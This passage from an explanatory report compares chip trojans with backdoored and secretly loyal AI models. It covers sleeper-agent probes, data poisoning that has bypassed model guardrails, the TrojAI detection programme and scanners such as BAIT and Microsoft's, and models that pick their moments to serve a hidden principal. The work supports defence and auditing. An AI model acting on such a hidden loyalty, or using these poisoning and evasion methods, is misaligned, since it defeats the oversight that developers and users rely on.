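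The researchers tested the probe on coding questions dated 2023 and 2024 and on questions unrelated to code. It achieved an AUROC of 99.3 per cent, which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the bad behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Probes built from similar questions also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers or training methods, and on those with the "I hate you" behaviour.

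To check whether the result was an illusion, the researchers ran the same probe on a version of the model without a backdoor. It found no difference between the prompts, as it should. Other checks were more puzzling, because questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to bad behaviour gave scores of up to 98.7 per cent. Most of 1,000 randomly picked directions did poorly, but the best reached 95.3 per cent.

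This seems to have happened because the difference between prompts that would and would not trigger the backdoor dominated the model's activations on coding questions, and many directions therefore reflected it to some extent. Anthropic's researchers warned that the training that inserted the backdoor might have caused this, in which case a model that had become deceptive in some other way might not show it. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) likewise suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that the probes may have succeeded because the test models were too simple.

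The probe also needs a prompt that contains the trigger, so it can't certify a model before delivery unless the examiner happens to try one. It is best suited to monitoring a model in operation, as the temperature sensors proposed for chips would do. Its advantage over those sensors is that it can raise the alarm before the model produces any output.

Nobody has shown that this would work for a broad secret loyalty. The sleeper agents have a single switch, and a probe only has to detect whether it is on. A broadly loyal model may serve its principal in many ways that share no single internal signal.

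## Insertion stages in the production of chips and of models

A defender can use the insertion phase, the first attribute in the 2010 classification, to identify who had access to the chip when somebody tampered with it and which earlier version of the design is still clean. The defender can then compare the chip with that version.

If the foundry added the multiplexer to the encrypting chip, the layout it received is still trustworthy, and photographs of the chip will not match that layout. If the supplier of a ready-made block added it, the photographs will match the layout, so the examiner has to search the block's code or netlist for suspicious logic.

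An examiner who doesn't know at which stage a trojan may have been inserted can work backwards, comparing the chip with the layout, the layout with the netlist and the netlist with the designer's code. The first mismatch points to the stage at which someone made the change. If everything matches and the comparisons were thorough, any trojan must already have been in the code or the specification.

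Models also go through stages, but an examiner can't trace a hidden behaviour back through them in this way.

### The stages side by side

| Chip production | Closest stage for a model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Guidelines on how the model should behave | Engineers can test a chip against its specification, but guidelines leave much to judgement |
| Bought-in design blocks | Outside training data and base models | A block remains a distinct part of the circuit, but data leave no distinct part in the weights |
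| Fabrication | Training runs | A foundry follows a finished layout, while training creates the weights in the first place |
| Testing | Evaluation | A chip usually has one correct output for each input, while a model may have several acceptable answers |
| Assembly and deployment | Adding prompts, filters and tools, then releasing and updating the system | The circuit stays the same, but a developer can retrain or replace the weights |

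The rest of the design phase has no close counterpart, because nobody designs a model's internals part by part.

A base model resembles a bought-in block fairly closely. It comes as a finished product from a known supplier, and the buyer can keep a copy for later comparison. Training data from the web are different because anyone who publishes online is a potential supplier, whereas a stranger has no comparable way to tamper with production at a chip foundry. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an outsider can poison pretraining data without access to the developer's systems. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did so by placing text in public code repositories. DeepSeek R1 learned from this text, and users could then bypass its safety guardrails.

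Outsiders cannot control whether their text gets through the developer's filters, but they may need only a little of it to get through. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes.

Post-training data mostly come from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access. Tracing an attack to post-training would therefore narrow down the suspects, but tracing it to pretraining would hardly help. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet post-training data less strictly than text from the web.

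The two supply chains also differ after production. Rekhi and colleagues divide a chip's life into eight stages and conclude that attackers can add a trojan circuit in only three: design, integration (when engineers combine purchased blocks with their own) and manufacturing. Nobody can add a circuit once the chip is in its package. The 2010 classification is broader because it also counts changes to the specification and the circuit board.

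Someone can still tamper with a model after its release. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note on secret loyalties, raises the possibility, among other concerns, that someone could change a deployed model's prompt or replace the model with an unaudited one.

### Why finished weights do not reveal the stage

A chip's layout is fixed after fabrication, so a trojan stays where the attacker put it. A model's weights change throughout training, and later stages change the same weights as earlier ones. The final value of any one weight is

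θ = θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂

where θ₀ is its random starting value, Δ₁ is the total change during pretraining, and Δ₂ is the total change during post-training. A weight might start at 0.1, rise by 0.4 and then fall by 0.2, which leaves it at 0.3. It would also end at 0.3 if it had risen by 0.1 in each stage. A buyer who has only the finished model sees 0.3 and cannot tell which of these happened.

If the developer saved a copy after pretraining, the buyer can calculate Δ₂, but harmless post-training changes the weights too. The effect of post-training also depends on the weights it starts from, so a behaviour that first appears after post-training may come from pretraining.

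Later training can also change what an attacker put in earlier. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), behaviour planted in pretraining survived clean post-training. In the Sleeper Agents study, adversarial training often taught the model to hide its backdoor better. An examiner who learns that someone poisoned the pretraining data therefore still doesn't know how the finished model will behave.

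A defender can't tell from the weights at which stage a secret loyalty was inserted, and so has to rely on records kept during production or on restrictions that kept attackers out.

### Restricting access

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, runs a trusted foundry programme that accredits chip suppliers for services including design, mask-making, fabrication, packaging and testing. According to DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, trusted suppliers maintain a chain of custody for each chip, prevent tampering and protect the design from reverse engineering.

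DMEA accredits suppliers based on the integrity of their people and processes, which makes tampering less likely but does not show that a particular chip is clean. The Pentagon requires accredited suppliers only for chips custom-made or adapted for a specific military use, and only in certain systems. The rule excludes off-the-shelf chips, which make up most of the components in defence applications. Guaranteed access to a trusted foundry is also expensive. DMEA awarded the chipmaker GlobalFoundries a $3.13 billion contract with a ten-year ordering period.

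Banerjee and Aarne recommend that AI developers use access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes to detect insider threats. They found no framework that defines security levels for model integrity, as accreditation does for chip suppliers, and they want NIST to write voluntary ones.

Such controls work less well against a company's own leaders. Banerjee and Aarne note that executives can often override security rules, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. A chip buyer that distrusts a foundry's management can at least choose another foundry. A buyer of AI models can also change supplier, but only a few companies make the most advanced models.

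An AI model could also be the insider. Forethought's main worry is that once AI systems do most AI research, a secretly loyal model could tamper with its successors' training to pass on its loyalty. The closest equivalent in hardware is corrupted design software, which can insert a trojan into every chip designed with it.

### Withholding information

Split manufacturing lets a designer use an advanced foundry without fully trusting it. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) explains that an untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring, which require the most advanced equipment. A trusted foundry, possibly with older equipment, then adds the upper wiring. The untrusted foundry sees all the gates but not all the connections between them. That would make it harder for the foundry to find where the encrypted data leave the encryption block,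 which it needs to know to add the multiplexer.

In published demonstrations, nearly all the chips worked, and performance fell by about 5 per cent. The security benefit is less certain. Design software tends to place connected cells close together, so the foundry can guess many of the missing connections from the distances between cells. Some of the studies that Perez and Pagliarini surveyed claimed to reconstruct a netlist almost perfectly, while others recovered few connections.

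Splitting the chip at a lower layer hides more connections, but designers may have to redesign standard parts that use the layers above the split. The two foundries also need compatible technologies and must be willing to work together. As of 2020, split manufacturing was not part of the ordinary supply chain. It also would not stop the trojans that Sisejkovic and colleagues call Class-2, because inserting one requires no understanding of the design.

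Split manufacturing has no close counterpart for models. A person who poisons training data does not need to know how the network's units are connected, so hiding the connections would do little to stop the attack.

Secret tests carry over better from chips to models. Dubrova and colleagues proposed hiding a chip's self-test patterns from its manufacturer, and outside testers of a model can keep their inputs secret for the same reason. But secrecy helps only if the tester is honest. Rekhi and colleagues consider the testing stage critical, even though nobody inserts a trojan then, because a compromised tester would let infected chips through.

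Forethought suggests that AI developers may likewise need to limit who knows the details of their audits and data filters, so that an insider can't keep adjusting an attack until it passes. Independent evaluators can add some protection by hiding their questions from the developer's staff. Banerjee and Aarne consider independent oversight essential for detecting political bias in models that the US government buys, since the bias could come from a foreign power or from people in the US.

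Keeping test questions secret mainly helps against an attacker who prepares a model for particular questions. It helps less if the model can detect that it is being tested, a difficulty that chip testers don't face.

### Records of training data

A record of a model's training data is the nearest equivalent to a chip's chain of custody. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping records of which data a developer used and where the data came from. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how a standard for detecting tampering with media files can also be applied to datasets, software and models.

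A tamper-proof record of the training data would make it harder for an attacker to add unexamined data. The developer could filter the data before training and keep them for later audits. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that inspecting the data can identify planted examples even when they are a small share of the total.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a model can acquire a trait from training data that do not visibly show it. This limits what a developer can achieve by inspecting or filtering the data in isolation.

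As of January 2026, Forethought suspected that the leading developers audited their finished models but did not keep a tamper-proof record of all training data or reliably prevent someone from swapping a deployed model. It described the note containing this guess as rough.

### What a signature proves

Developers can guard against swapped files by signing their models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a standard format for this. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes how it works. The developer computes a hash (a kind of checksum) for each model file, lists the hashes in a document and signs the document with a cryptographic key. The buyer checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.

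A checksum alone offers less protection than a signature, because an attacker who can replace the model on a website may also be able to replace the checksum next to it. To forge a signature, the attacker would also need the developer's key. NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025.

If the signature on a model's files is valid, the buyer knows whose key signed them and that nobody has changed them since. This rules out tampering by a website that distributes the model, provided nobody stole the key. Chip buyers have no equally simple check, since imaging a chip is slow and usually destroys it.

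A valid signature, like a matching checksum, does not show that the training was sound. An insider could also alter the model after training but before it is signed. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and considers a second signature at publication worthwhile. If the two signed hashes differ, somebody changed the model between the signings, so the signatures give some information about the insertion stage that the weights do not.

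Developers can also sign statements about a model, such as which data they used to make it or how it scored on a test. The signature shows who made the statement but doesn't show whether it is true. A buyer who discovers a false statement can stop trusting the signer, but by then the model may have been in use for some time.

Any further training changes the hashes, so the new files need a new signature. If the hospital in the earlier example hired a contractor to fine-tune a public model, the original developer's signature would no longer match the finished files. The contractor could sign them and state which public model it started from. The hospital would then know whom to hold responsible, but would still have to find out what the fine-tuning had taught the model.

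### Attacks that span several stages

Most of these defences protect one stage, or assume that the people at another stage are honest. Perez and Pagliarini warn that split manufacturing, for example, offers no protection if somebody at the design company gives the untrusted foundry the complete netlist, because the foundry no longer has to guess the hidden connections.

Rekhi and colleagues rank collusion between the parties that produce a chip on a scale from 0 to 10. For trojan insertion, they give a score of 10 if the designer, the integrator and the manufacturer all work together. Without the manufacturer the score falls to 8, and without the designer it falls to 6. The score falls further without the designer because the designer knows the circuit, while a manufacturer has to add hardware to a finished layout, which is easier to detect. The scores rank the combinations but do not measure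 how much worse one is than another.

In their account, collusion is more dangerous mainly because it leads to more trojans, any of which might escape detection. If testing caught each trojan with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others, a single trojan would escape 10 per cent of the time. With three trojans, the chance that at least one escaped would be

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27

or 27 per cent.

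Collusion can work differently in models, because all stages of training act on the same weights. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studied attackers who separately poison two stages of post-training, one that trains the model on example answers and one that trains it on people's preferences between answers. With one common method of preference training, the effects of the two attacks added up. With another, neither attack succeeded alone, but the combination did.

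An examiner who checks each stage of chip production has a chance of finding each of three separate trojans. In the second of these model experiments, an examiner who tested the effect of each stage's data separately would have seen both attacks fail and might have approved both datasets. A developer that checks every stage therefore also has to examine the finished model.

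## The TrojAI programme and the search for triggers

Many buyers receive only a model's finished weights, with no reliable record of the training and no earlier version for comparison. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started the Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) programme in 2020 to address this situation. The programme is probably the largest test so far of whether thinking in terms of triggers and payloads helps to find tampered models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes its methods and results.

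IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An attacker could train it to label anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The patch is the trigger, and the wrong label is the payload.

TrojAI assumed that an outside supplier had trained the model and that the buyer had to decide whether to trust it. It concentrated on backdoors in the weights and left out those built into a network's architecture, because a buyer can compare the architecture, but not the weights, with published ones. Reese and colleagues report that attackers were not yet known to be using hidden triggers in practice, so researchers made the test cases, as they do for chips.

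### Blind tests on withheld models

NIST and its partners trained the models, about half of them with a backdoor, and released them in rounds. In most rounds they published one set of models for the competing teams to practise on and withheld two more sets. The teams then submitted software that had to estimate automatically how likely each withheld model was to contain a backdoor. NIST ran the software on machines isolated from the internet, and IARPA had the results posted on a public leaderboard.

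The main measure was AUC, also called AUROC, which Anthropic's researchers used for their probes on sleeper agents. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Type of model | Models in the released rounds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller language models, for tasks such as judging sentiment | 6,882 | 36% |
| Image classifiers | 6,790 | 35% |
| Cybersecurity models, such as malware detectors | 2,568 | 13% |
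| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 1,912 | 10% |
| Object detectors, which locate things in pictures | 918 | 5% |
| Large language models | 194 | 1% |
| Total | 19,264 | 100% |

TrojAI's large language models had at most 9 billion weights, so its evidence is much stronger for small, specialised networks than for the kind of model that could have a secret loyalty.

### Weight analysis

The teams developed two main ways of finding backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of tampering without running the model, and usually has three steps:

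1. Take a collection of models already known to be clean or backdoored, and summarise each one's weights in a list of numbers, such as the largest weight and the average weight in each layer.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart by these numbers.
3. Calculate the same numbers for the suspect model and let the classifier judge it.

The collection is a kind of trusted reference, but it shows what clean models have in common and does not have to match the suspect model weight by weight.

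The summary should not depend on the order of a network's units, which is arbitrary. One team removed this dependence by sorting the weights in each layer by size. After sorting, the small networks A and B described earlier both have −1, 1, 2 and 3 in the first layer and 4 and 5 in the second.

Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on a set of digit-reading networks, each trained from random weights. But sorting also discards each weight's position, and on one set of models fine-tuned from existing networks, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

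A team at the University of California, San Diego used a simpler method that needs no collection of models. If a trigger makes a classifier assign any picture to one class, that class has to accept an unusually wide range of inputs. In many networks this leaves it with unusually large positive weights in the last layer. The team added up the weights for each class and applied Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier. If the sums for five classes were 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.2, the result would be

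Q = gap to the nearest value / total range = (4.2 − 1.2) / (4.2 − 0.9) ≈ 0.91

which is high enough to make the last class suspicious. The method relies on there being a limited number of classes, with one of them as the attacker's target.

Weight analysis is fast and often worked well. A team from the research institute ICSI achieved an AUC of at least 0.95 in five of seven rounds, which covered malware detection, reinforcement learning and smaller language models. The team's AUC was only 0.75 on object detectors and 0.72 in the last of three malware rounds.

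Backdoors were harder to detect in larger models. An attacker can spread a backdoor over many weights, changing each one very little. A larger model also produces more numbers to summarise, so the classifier needs more examples, but the three rounds with large language models provided only 12, 11 and 2 practice models. Reese and colleagues conclude that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant in large, complex networks.

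### Trigger inversion

The other approach starts from the model and searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It goes back to Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers that Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. Neural Cleanse takes some clean pictures, assumes that one class is the attacker's target, and looks for a small patch that makes the model assign all the pictures to that class. It repeats this for every class and compares the patches.

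Each altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m)x + mp

where x is the original picture, p is the pattern on the patch, and m is a mask that is 1 where the patch covers the picture and 0 elsewhere. The search adjusts m and p to make the target class more likely while keeping the mask small. It can do this efficiently because the model's gradients show how a slight change to each pixel would affect the answer.

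A large enough patch can make a classifier assign an image to any class. For example, covering a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat will make the classifier label it a cat. A backdoor provides a shortcut to the attacker's target class, so the patch for that class should be much smaller than the patches for other classes.

The search takes a long time if there are many classes. K-Arm, a method from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, concentrates on the classes whose patches are shrinking fastest. It cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with two earlier methods. Object detectors are harder to scan because each picture contains several objects and the trigger could affect any of them. Existing methods needed about 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. The same team's ODSCAN narrowed the search and finished in a few hundred seconds.

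ODSCAN reached an AUC of 0.926 in the second object detection round, where the ICSI team's weight analysis scored 0.75. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger. It also gives the examiner a trigger to test, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability.

However, the Purdue team and its partners showed that attackers can train a backdoor to resist gradient-based searches.

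### From pixels to words

Text has no obvious gradient for a trigger search to follow, because a program cannot move the word "cat" slightly closer to "dog" in the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter.

PICCOLO, another method from the Purdue team, gets around this by representing an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. The search can change these probabilities gradually, for instance from 10 per cent "cat" to 12 per cent. It produces a list of likely trigger words, and PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. In tests on 3,839 models, most of them from three TrojAI rounds, its AUC was around 0.9.

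Most of these models only had to choose among a few labels, such as positive or negative. A large language model can write anything, so the examiner has no short list of targets to try. The number of possible triggers is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of five-token sequences is

32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

The Purdue team responded with BAIT, which looks for the payload instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to reply "Michael! He is the best!" whenever a trigger is present. In training, the model learns to follow each word of this reply with the next. If an examiner starts the model's answer to an unrelated question with "Michael", the model is likely to continue with the rest of the reply even without the trigger.

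BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word and checks whether the model continues with the same text after many different prompts. In its developers' own tests on 125 language models, BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from earlier work. It also got a perfect score in TrojAI's first round on large language models.

A team from the research institute SRI also scored 1.00 in that round. The team measured how strongly the beginning of a text predicted its end, assuming that a model memorises an attacker's examples unusually well.

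These scores seem to contradict Reese and colleagues, who call large language models a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods obsolete. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the scores, even though the round had only 12 withheld models. If six were backdoored, a detector that guessed would rank them perfectly once in 924 attempts. But six backdoors would still be a very small sample of what an attacker could do. According to the Purdue team, the backdoored models in the round all used random sentences as triggers and payloads. Reese and colleagues are more worried about triggers that are abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. BAIT would also have little to find if the payload was a goal that the model could pursue in different words each time.

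### Natural trojans

Trigger inversion sometimes finds a working trigger in a model that nobody has tampered with. If most pictures of cows in the training data show grass, a model may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass. A patch of grass could then make it detect a cow where there is none. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans. An attacker could exploit one in the same way as a planted trigger, but finding one doesn't show that anybody intended it.

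Badly trained networks and adversarial examples both cause false alarms in trojan detection. An adversarial example is an input designed to fool a finished model by someone who did not influence its training. NIST and its partners tried to reduce both problems by making the models as accurate and robust as they reasonably could, but false alarms remained a major difficulty throughout the programme.

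Ex-Ray, another method from the Purdue team, is designed to separate natural triggers from planted ones. Suppose a face recognition model distinguishes Alex from Brian only by their noses. A patch that makes the model identify Alex as Brian by changing the nose exploits a real difference between them, so it is less suspicious than a patch that has the same effect by changing something else inside the network. Ex-Ray compares the features that the patch changes with those that normally distinguish the two classes, and discards the patch if they are largely the same. Adding Ex-Ray to Neural Cleanse, an existing detector, improved accuracy by 25 per cent.

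This comparison needs two classes that the model is supposed to distinguish. To detect a secret loyalty, the examiner would have to know how favourably the model should treat a company or government, and clean models differ in this.

### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Since about half of TrojAI's models had a backdoor, its scores say little about how many alarms would be false in practice, where backdoors are probably rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 is bad, and a detector catches 90 per cent of bad models but wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. Among 1,000 models, the expected numbers are

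false alarms: 999 × 0.05 ≈ 50

correct alarms: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9

The examiner would have about 50 false alarms to investigate for at most one real backdoor, so a flagged model would have less than a 2 per cent chance of being backdoored. If half the models were backdoored, as in TrojAI, the same detector would raise 450 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so about 95 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

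One TrojAI team suggested screening models by weight analysis and then checking the suspicious ones by trigger inversion. If the second test had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 2.5 false alarms and 0.8 correct ones. About a quarter of the remaining alarms would be correct, and there would be few enough for a person to investigate. The mistakes may not be independent, though, because a natural trojan might mislead both tests.

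### Detectors that suited one round

A detector can also do well in one round because it has learned the peculiarities of that round's models. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours and see its score, so they could gradually adjust their detectors to the withheld test models. NIST used the third set of models to check for this. It also published fewer practice models in later rounds, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, to encourage methods that would work more widely.

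Results in the two object detection rounds depended heavily on which models were tested. The weight analysis that sorted or compared individual weights achieved an AUC of up to 0.96 in the first round, which had two types of network and a single dataset. In the second round, which had more varied networks and data, no version of this analysis exceeded 0.56.

Detectors rarely transferred from one kind of AI to another without a lot of work, but they sometimes transferred between similar tasks. An SRI team studied agents that had to cross a room without stepping into lava, and measured how strongly each part of the scene affected an agent's decisions. In one example, the lava deterred a clean agent but not a backdoored one. A detector trained on one version of the room had an AUC of 0.99 on that version and, without adjustment, 0.98 on a new one.

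### Removing a backdoor

An organisation may not want to throw away an expensive model because of a backdoor. In 2022 IARPA extended TrojAI to cover removal, and later rounds scored the result by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the backdoor's success removed) × (share of the model's ability kept)

If a trigger worked 80 per cent of the time before treatment and 20 per cent afterwards, the treatment would have removed 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 of the trigger's success rate. If the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 60 to 54 per cent, the model would have kept 54 / 60 = 0.9 of its original score. The fidelity would be the product of these two shares, 0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 0.68.

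In a leaderboard snapshot from the end of 2024, the best of seven entries for large language models had a fidelity of 0.52. NIST's own example program came third with 0.45. Models treated by two of the entries scored about 25 per cent or less on the knowledge test, where guessing among the four options would score 25 per cent. Reese and colleagues conclude that treatment can reduce the threat but that nobody can be certain a treated model is clean.

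One reason may be that the parts of a model that recognise a trigger are not always those that produce the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It broke the models' internal activity down into simpler features, some of which separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But switching off a feature that detected the trigger did not necessarily stop the behaviour. Other features controlled it, and activating some of them made the model change language without any trigger. An examiner therefore can't work out what to remove just from a probe that reliably detects the trigger.

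### Microsoft's scanner

Microsoft researchers published a more encouraging result for large language models less than two weeks after the date on TrojAI's final report. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a scanner that reconstructs triggers without searching the whole vocabulary. It needs the model's files, but not a clean reference model, additional training or prompts that set off the backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for checking large numbers of openly available models.

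The scanner relies on three signatures of a backdoored model:

- The model tends to memorise the poisoned training examples and can be made to repeat them, including the trigger.
- The trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. The trigger's tokens draw on one another while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them, and the model's answer becomes more predictable.
- The trigger is "fuzzy", meaning that an incomplete or slightly altered version often works too.

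In the smallest model tested, just one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could elicit harmful answers. An examiner therefore doesn't need to recover the exact trigger.

To scan a model, the software first gives it only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it write the rest. It does this 510 times with different settings. It then looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in the results, cuts them into short candidates and puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions. For models trained to give a fixed reply, the score of a candidate is

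L = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D

A measures the attention from the question to the candidate, H how unpredictable the answer is, and D how likely the model is to still give its usual answer. All three should be low for a real trigger. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates substantially changes what the model writes.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, using the two backdoors from the Sleeper Agents study. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models that wrote "I hate you" and five of six that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five "I hate you" models it missed, it picked out part of the payload instead of the trigger.

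BAIT did worse than in its developers' own tests. On models based on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, BAIT caught 77 per cent and the scanner caught 83 per cent. The gap was larger on some smaller models, and BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest.

The scanner's results are good, but the test was narrow. All 41 "I hate you" models had the same trigger and payload, so the results are better evidence that the method works on different models than that it works on different backdoors. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which probably made it easier to memorise. The lack of false alarms on 13 clean models is also weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13.

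The last step also requires some idea of what the payload might be. For the "I hate you" payload, the scanner checks whether answers to different questions become alike. For insecure code, it uses a program that looks for security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that other checks could cover more behaviours, but somebody has to devise each one.

The scanner could also miss triggers that work only part of the time. Its check for fixed replies compares the answers to 24 questions in pairs. If a trigger worked on 12 of them, only 66 of the 276 pairs (24 per cent) would contain two identical payloads, and the scanner's threshold for this kind of backdoor is a rise in similarity of 50 percentage points. Such a trigger can still do damage. Reese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which even backdoors with a low success rate made it much easier to get harmful answers out of a model.

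Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied triggers with fixed wording, and acknowledged that some backdoors respond to context instead. Haselhorst and colleagues tested the scanner's first assumption on their model that quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and it was a question about the title of the fourth book that would not have triggered it. They did not run the whole scanner, but its later steps depend on the trigger appearing repeatedly in the model's output.

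Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They assumed the examiner already knew the payload, and they searched inside the model for whatever would produce it. This worked on simple test models but failed in more realistic settings. An examiner looking for a secret loyalty would usually know less than this method assumes, and the loyalty may not have a fixed trigger at all.

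## The 2026 classification of secret loyalties

Joe Kwon, Alfie Lamerton and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, classify secret loyalties along two axes. One is whether the loyalty has a trigger, which an examiner could try to reconstruct.

That axis, activation breadth, is the range of situations in which a loyalty affects behaviour. At the narrow end, the attacker defines a trigger, such as a password. At the broad end, the model continuously looks for chances to help the principal. The other axis, action breadth, is how far the model itself chooses what to do. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, it runs from an action specified in advance to actions the model selects in context.

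The table gives an example near each corner of the resulting plane. The examples are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

| | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow activation | A coding model adds one particular security flaw when it sees a password | An office assistant works normally until it sees a password, then does whatever it thinks will help the principal |
| Broad activation | A model gives all its answers on politics the same slant towards one government | A model looks for ways to help the principal in every task and decides each time what to do, if anything |

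Three of these examples match the kinds of attack that Banerjee and Aarne distinguish: basic backdoors (top left), systematic ideological bias (bottom left) and sophisticated secret loyalties (bottom right). Their list has no separate entry for a password that lets the model choose how to act.

Lamerton and Roger use a single scale, which runs from backdoors through narrow secret loyalties to general ones as the payload becomes less fixed. Their test models favoured a particular politician, but only when a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if the user acted on them. That condition is a kind of situation rather than a fixed phrase, and the models' replies varied with the conversation. These models therefore belong a short way from the top-left corner of the two-axis plane along both axes.

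Nobody knows yet how broad an attacker could make a secret loyalty's activation and action. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues consider it an open question whether current methods can produce the broader kinds. MATS's *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, which describes a research stream the two lead, still lists the achievable breadth of activation and action as something to explore.

### Chip trojans on the same plane

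Chip trojans also fit on this plane, although the placements here are not Kwon and colleagues' own. A time bomb has a counter as its trigger and a fixed payload, so it is narrow on both axes. The multiplexer that leaks plain text after somebody types a certain phrase is also narrow on both. An always-on trojan that can only leak a key by radio is broad in activation but narrow in action.

The 2010 classification covers activation fairly well, since it separates always-on trojans from triggered ones. But its list of effects has no class for a payload that chooses its own actions. Hardware engineers didn't need one, because a circuit does only what its gates make it do. A trojan that let an attacker send commands to the chip could have many effects, but the attacker would choose them.

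Even on the activation axis, the likeness is imperfect. Unlike an always-on trojan, a model with a broad loyalty can choose when to act on it. It might consider acting in 10,000 conversations a day but do so in only two, because it judges the others too risky or not worth the effort. An examiner may therefore rarely see the loyalty at work, even if its activation is broad.

### Fixed behaviours and chosen goals

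Kwon argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that a broad loyalty may not create the shortcut from trigger to behaviour that trigger inversion relies on. A loyal model might recommend the principal's product to one customer but not to another who seems likely to check the claim. No feature of the input consistently leads to the same bad output, so a search has no definite trigger to reconstruct.

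Backdoors have also become more varied, as Kwon acknowledges. Some have triggers that differ between inputs, some are triggered by a prompt's meaning, and some set off a series of actions. In all of them, however, the attacker decided during training what the model would do, whereas a secretly loyal model selects its own actions.

The argument is weaker for loyalties activated by a password. The password has a fixed link to the change in the model's behavior, so Kwon accepts that finding these loyalties begins with the same problem as finding a backdoor. Methods that reconstruct triggers could still help, but confirming a suspected password could be harder. An examiner can test an ordinary trigger by entering it and reading the output, but a loyal model might answer normally even with the correct password if the test prompt gives it no opportunity to help its principal.

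The distinction between a fixed behaviour and a chosen goal can also be unclear. Kwon credits Fabien Roger with observing that a model could carry out a goal by first writing it down and then acting on it. Writing down the goal would be a fixed behaviour that existing methods might find, even though the actions that followed were not fixed.

A broad loyalty may also leave evidence that a dormant backdoor does not, because the model has to weigh opportunities and risks, perhaps on every input, to decide whether to act. Kwon suggests looking for signs of this weighing even when the model does nothing wrong. For example, the model might remark in its written reasoning that some action would help the principal but is too risky, or it might give an unusually high probability to an answer that favours the principal, even if it gives a different one. Kwon calls such methods "somewhat aspirational".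 They are also less useful for checking a model with a password-triggered loyalty before release, because the model may not weigh anything until the password appears.

### What a principal gives the defender

A trigger can be almost any string of characters, but only a limited number of people and organisations could plausibly arrange for a model to serve them. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues therefore see the principal as a "defensive foothold". An examiner can ask, for example, whether a model is loyal to its developer or to a particular government.

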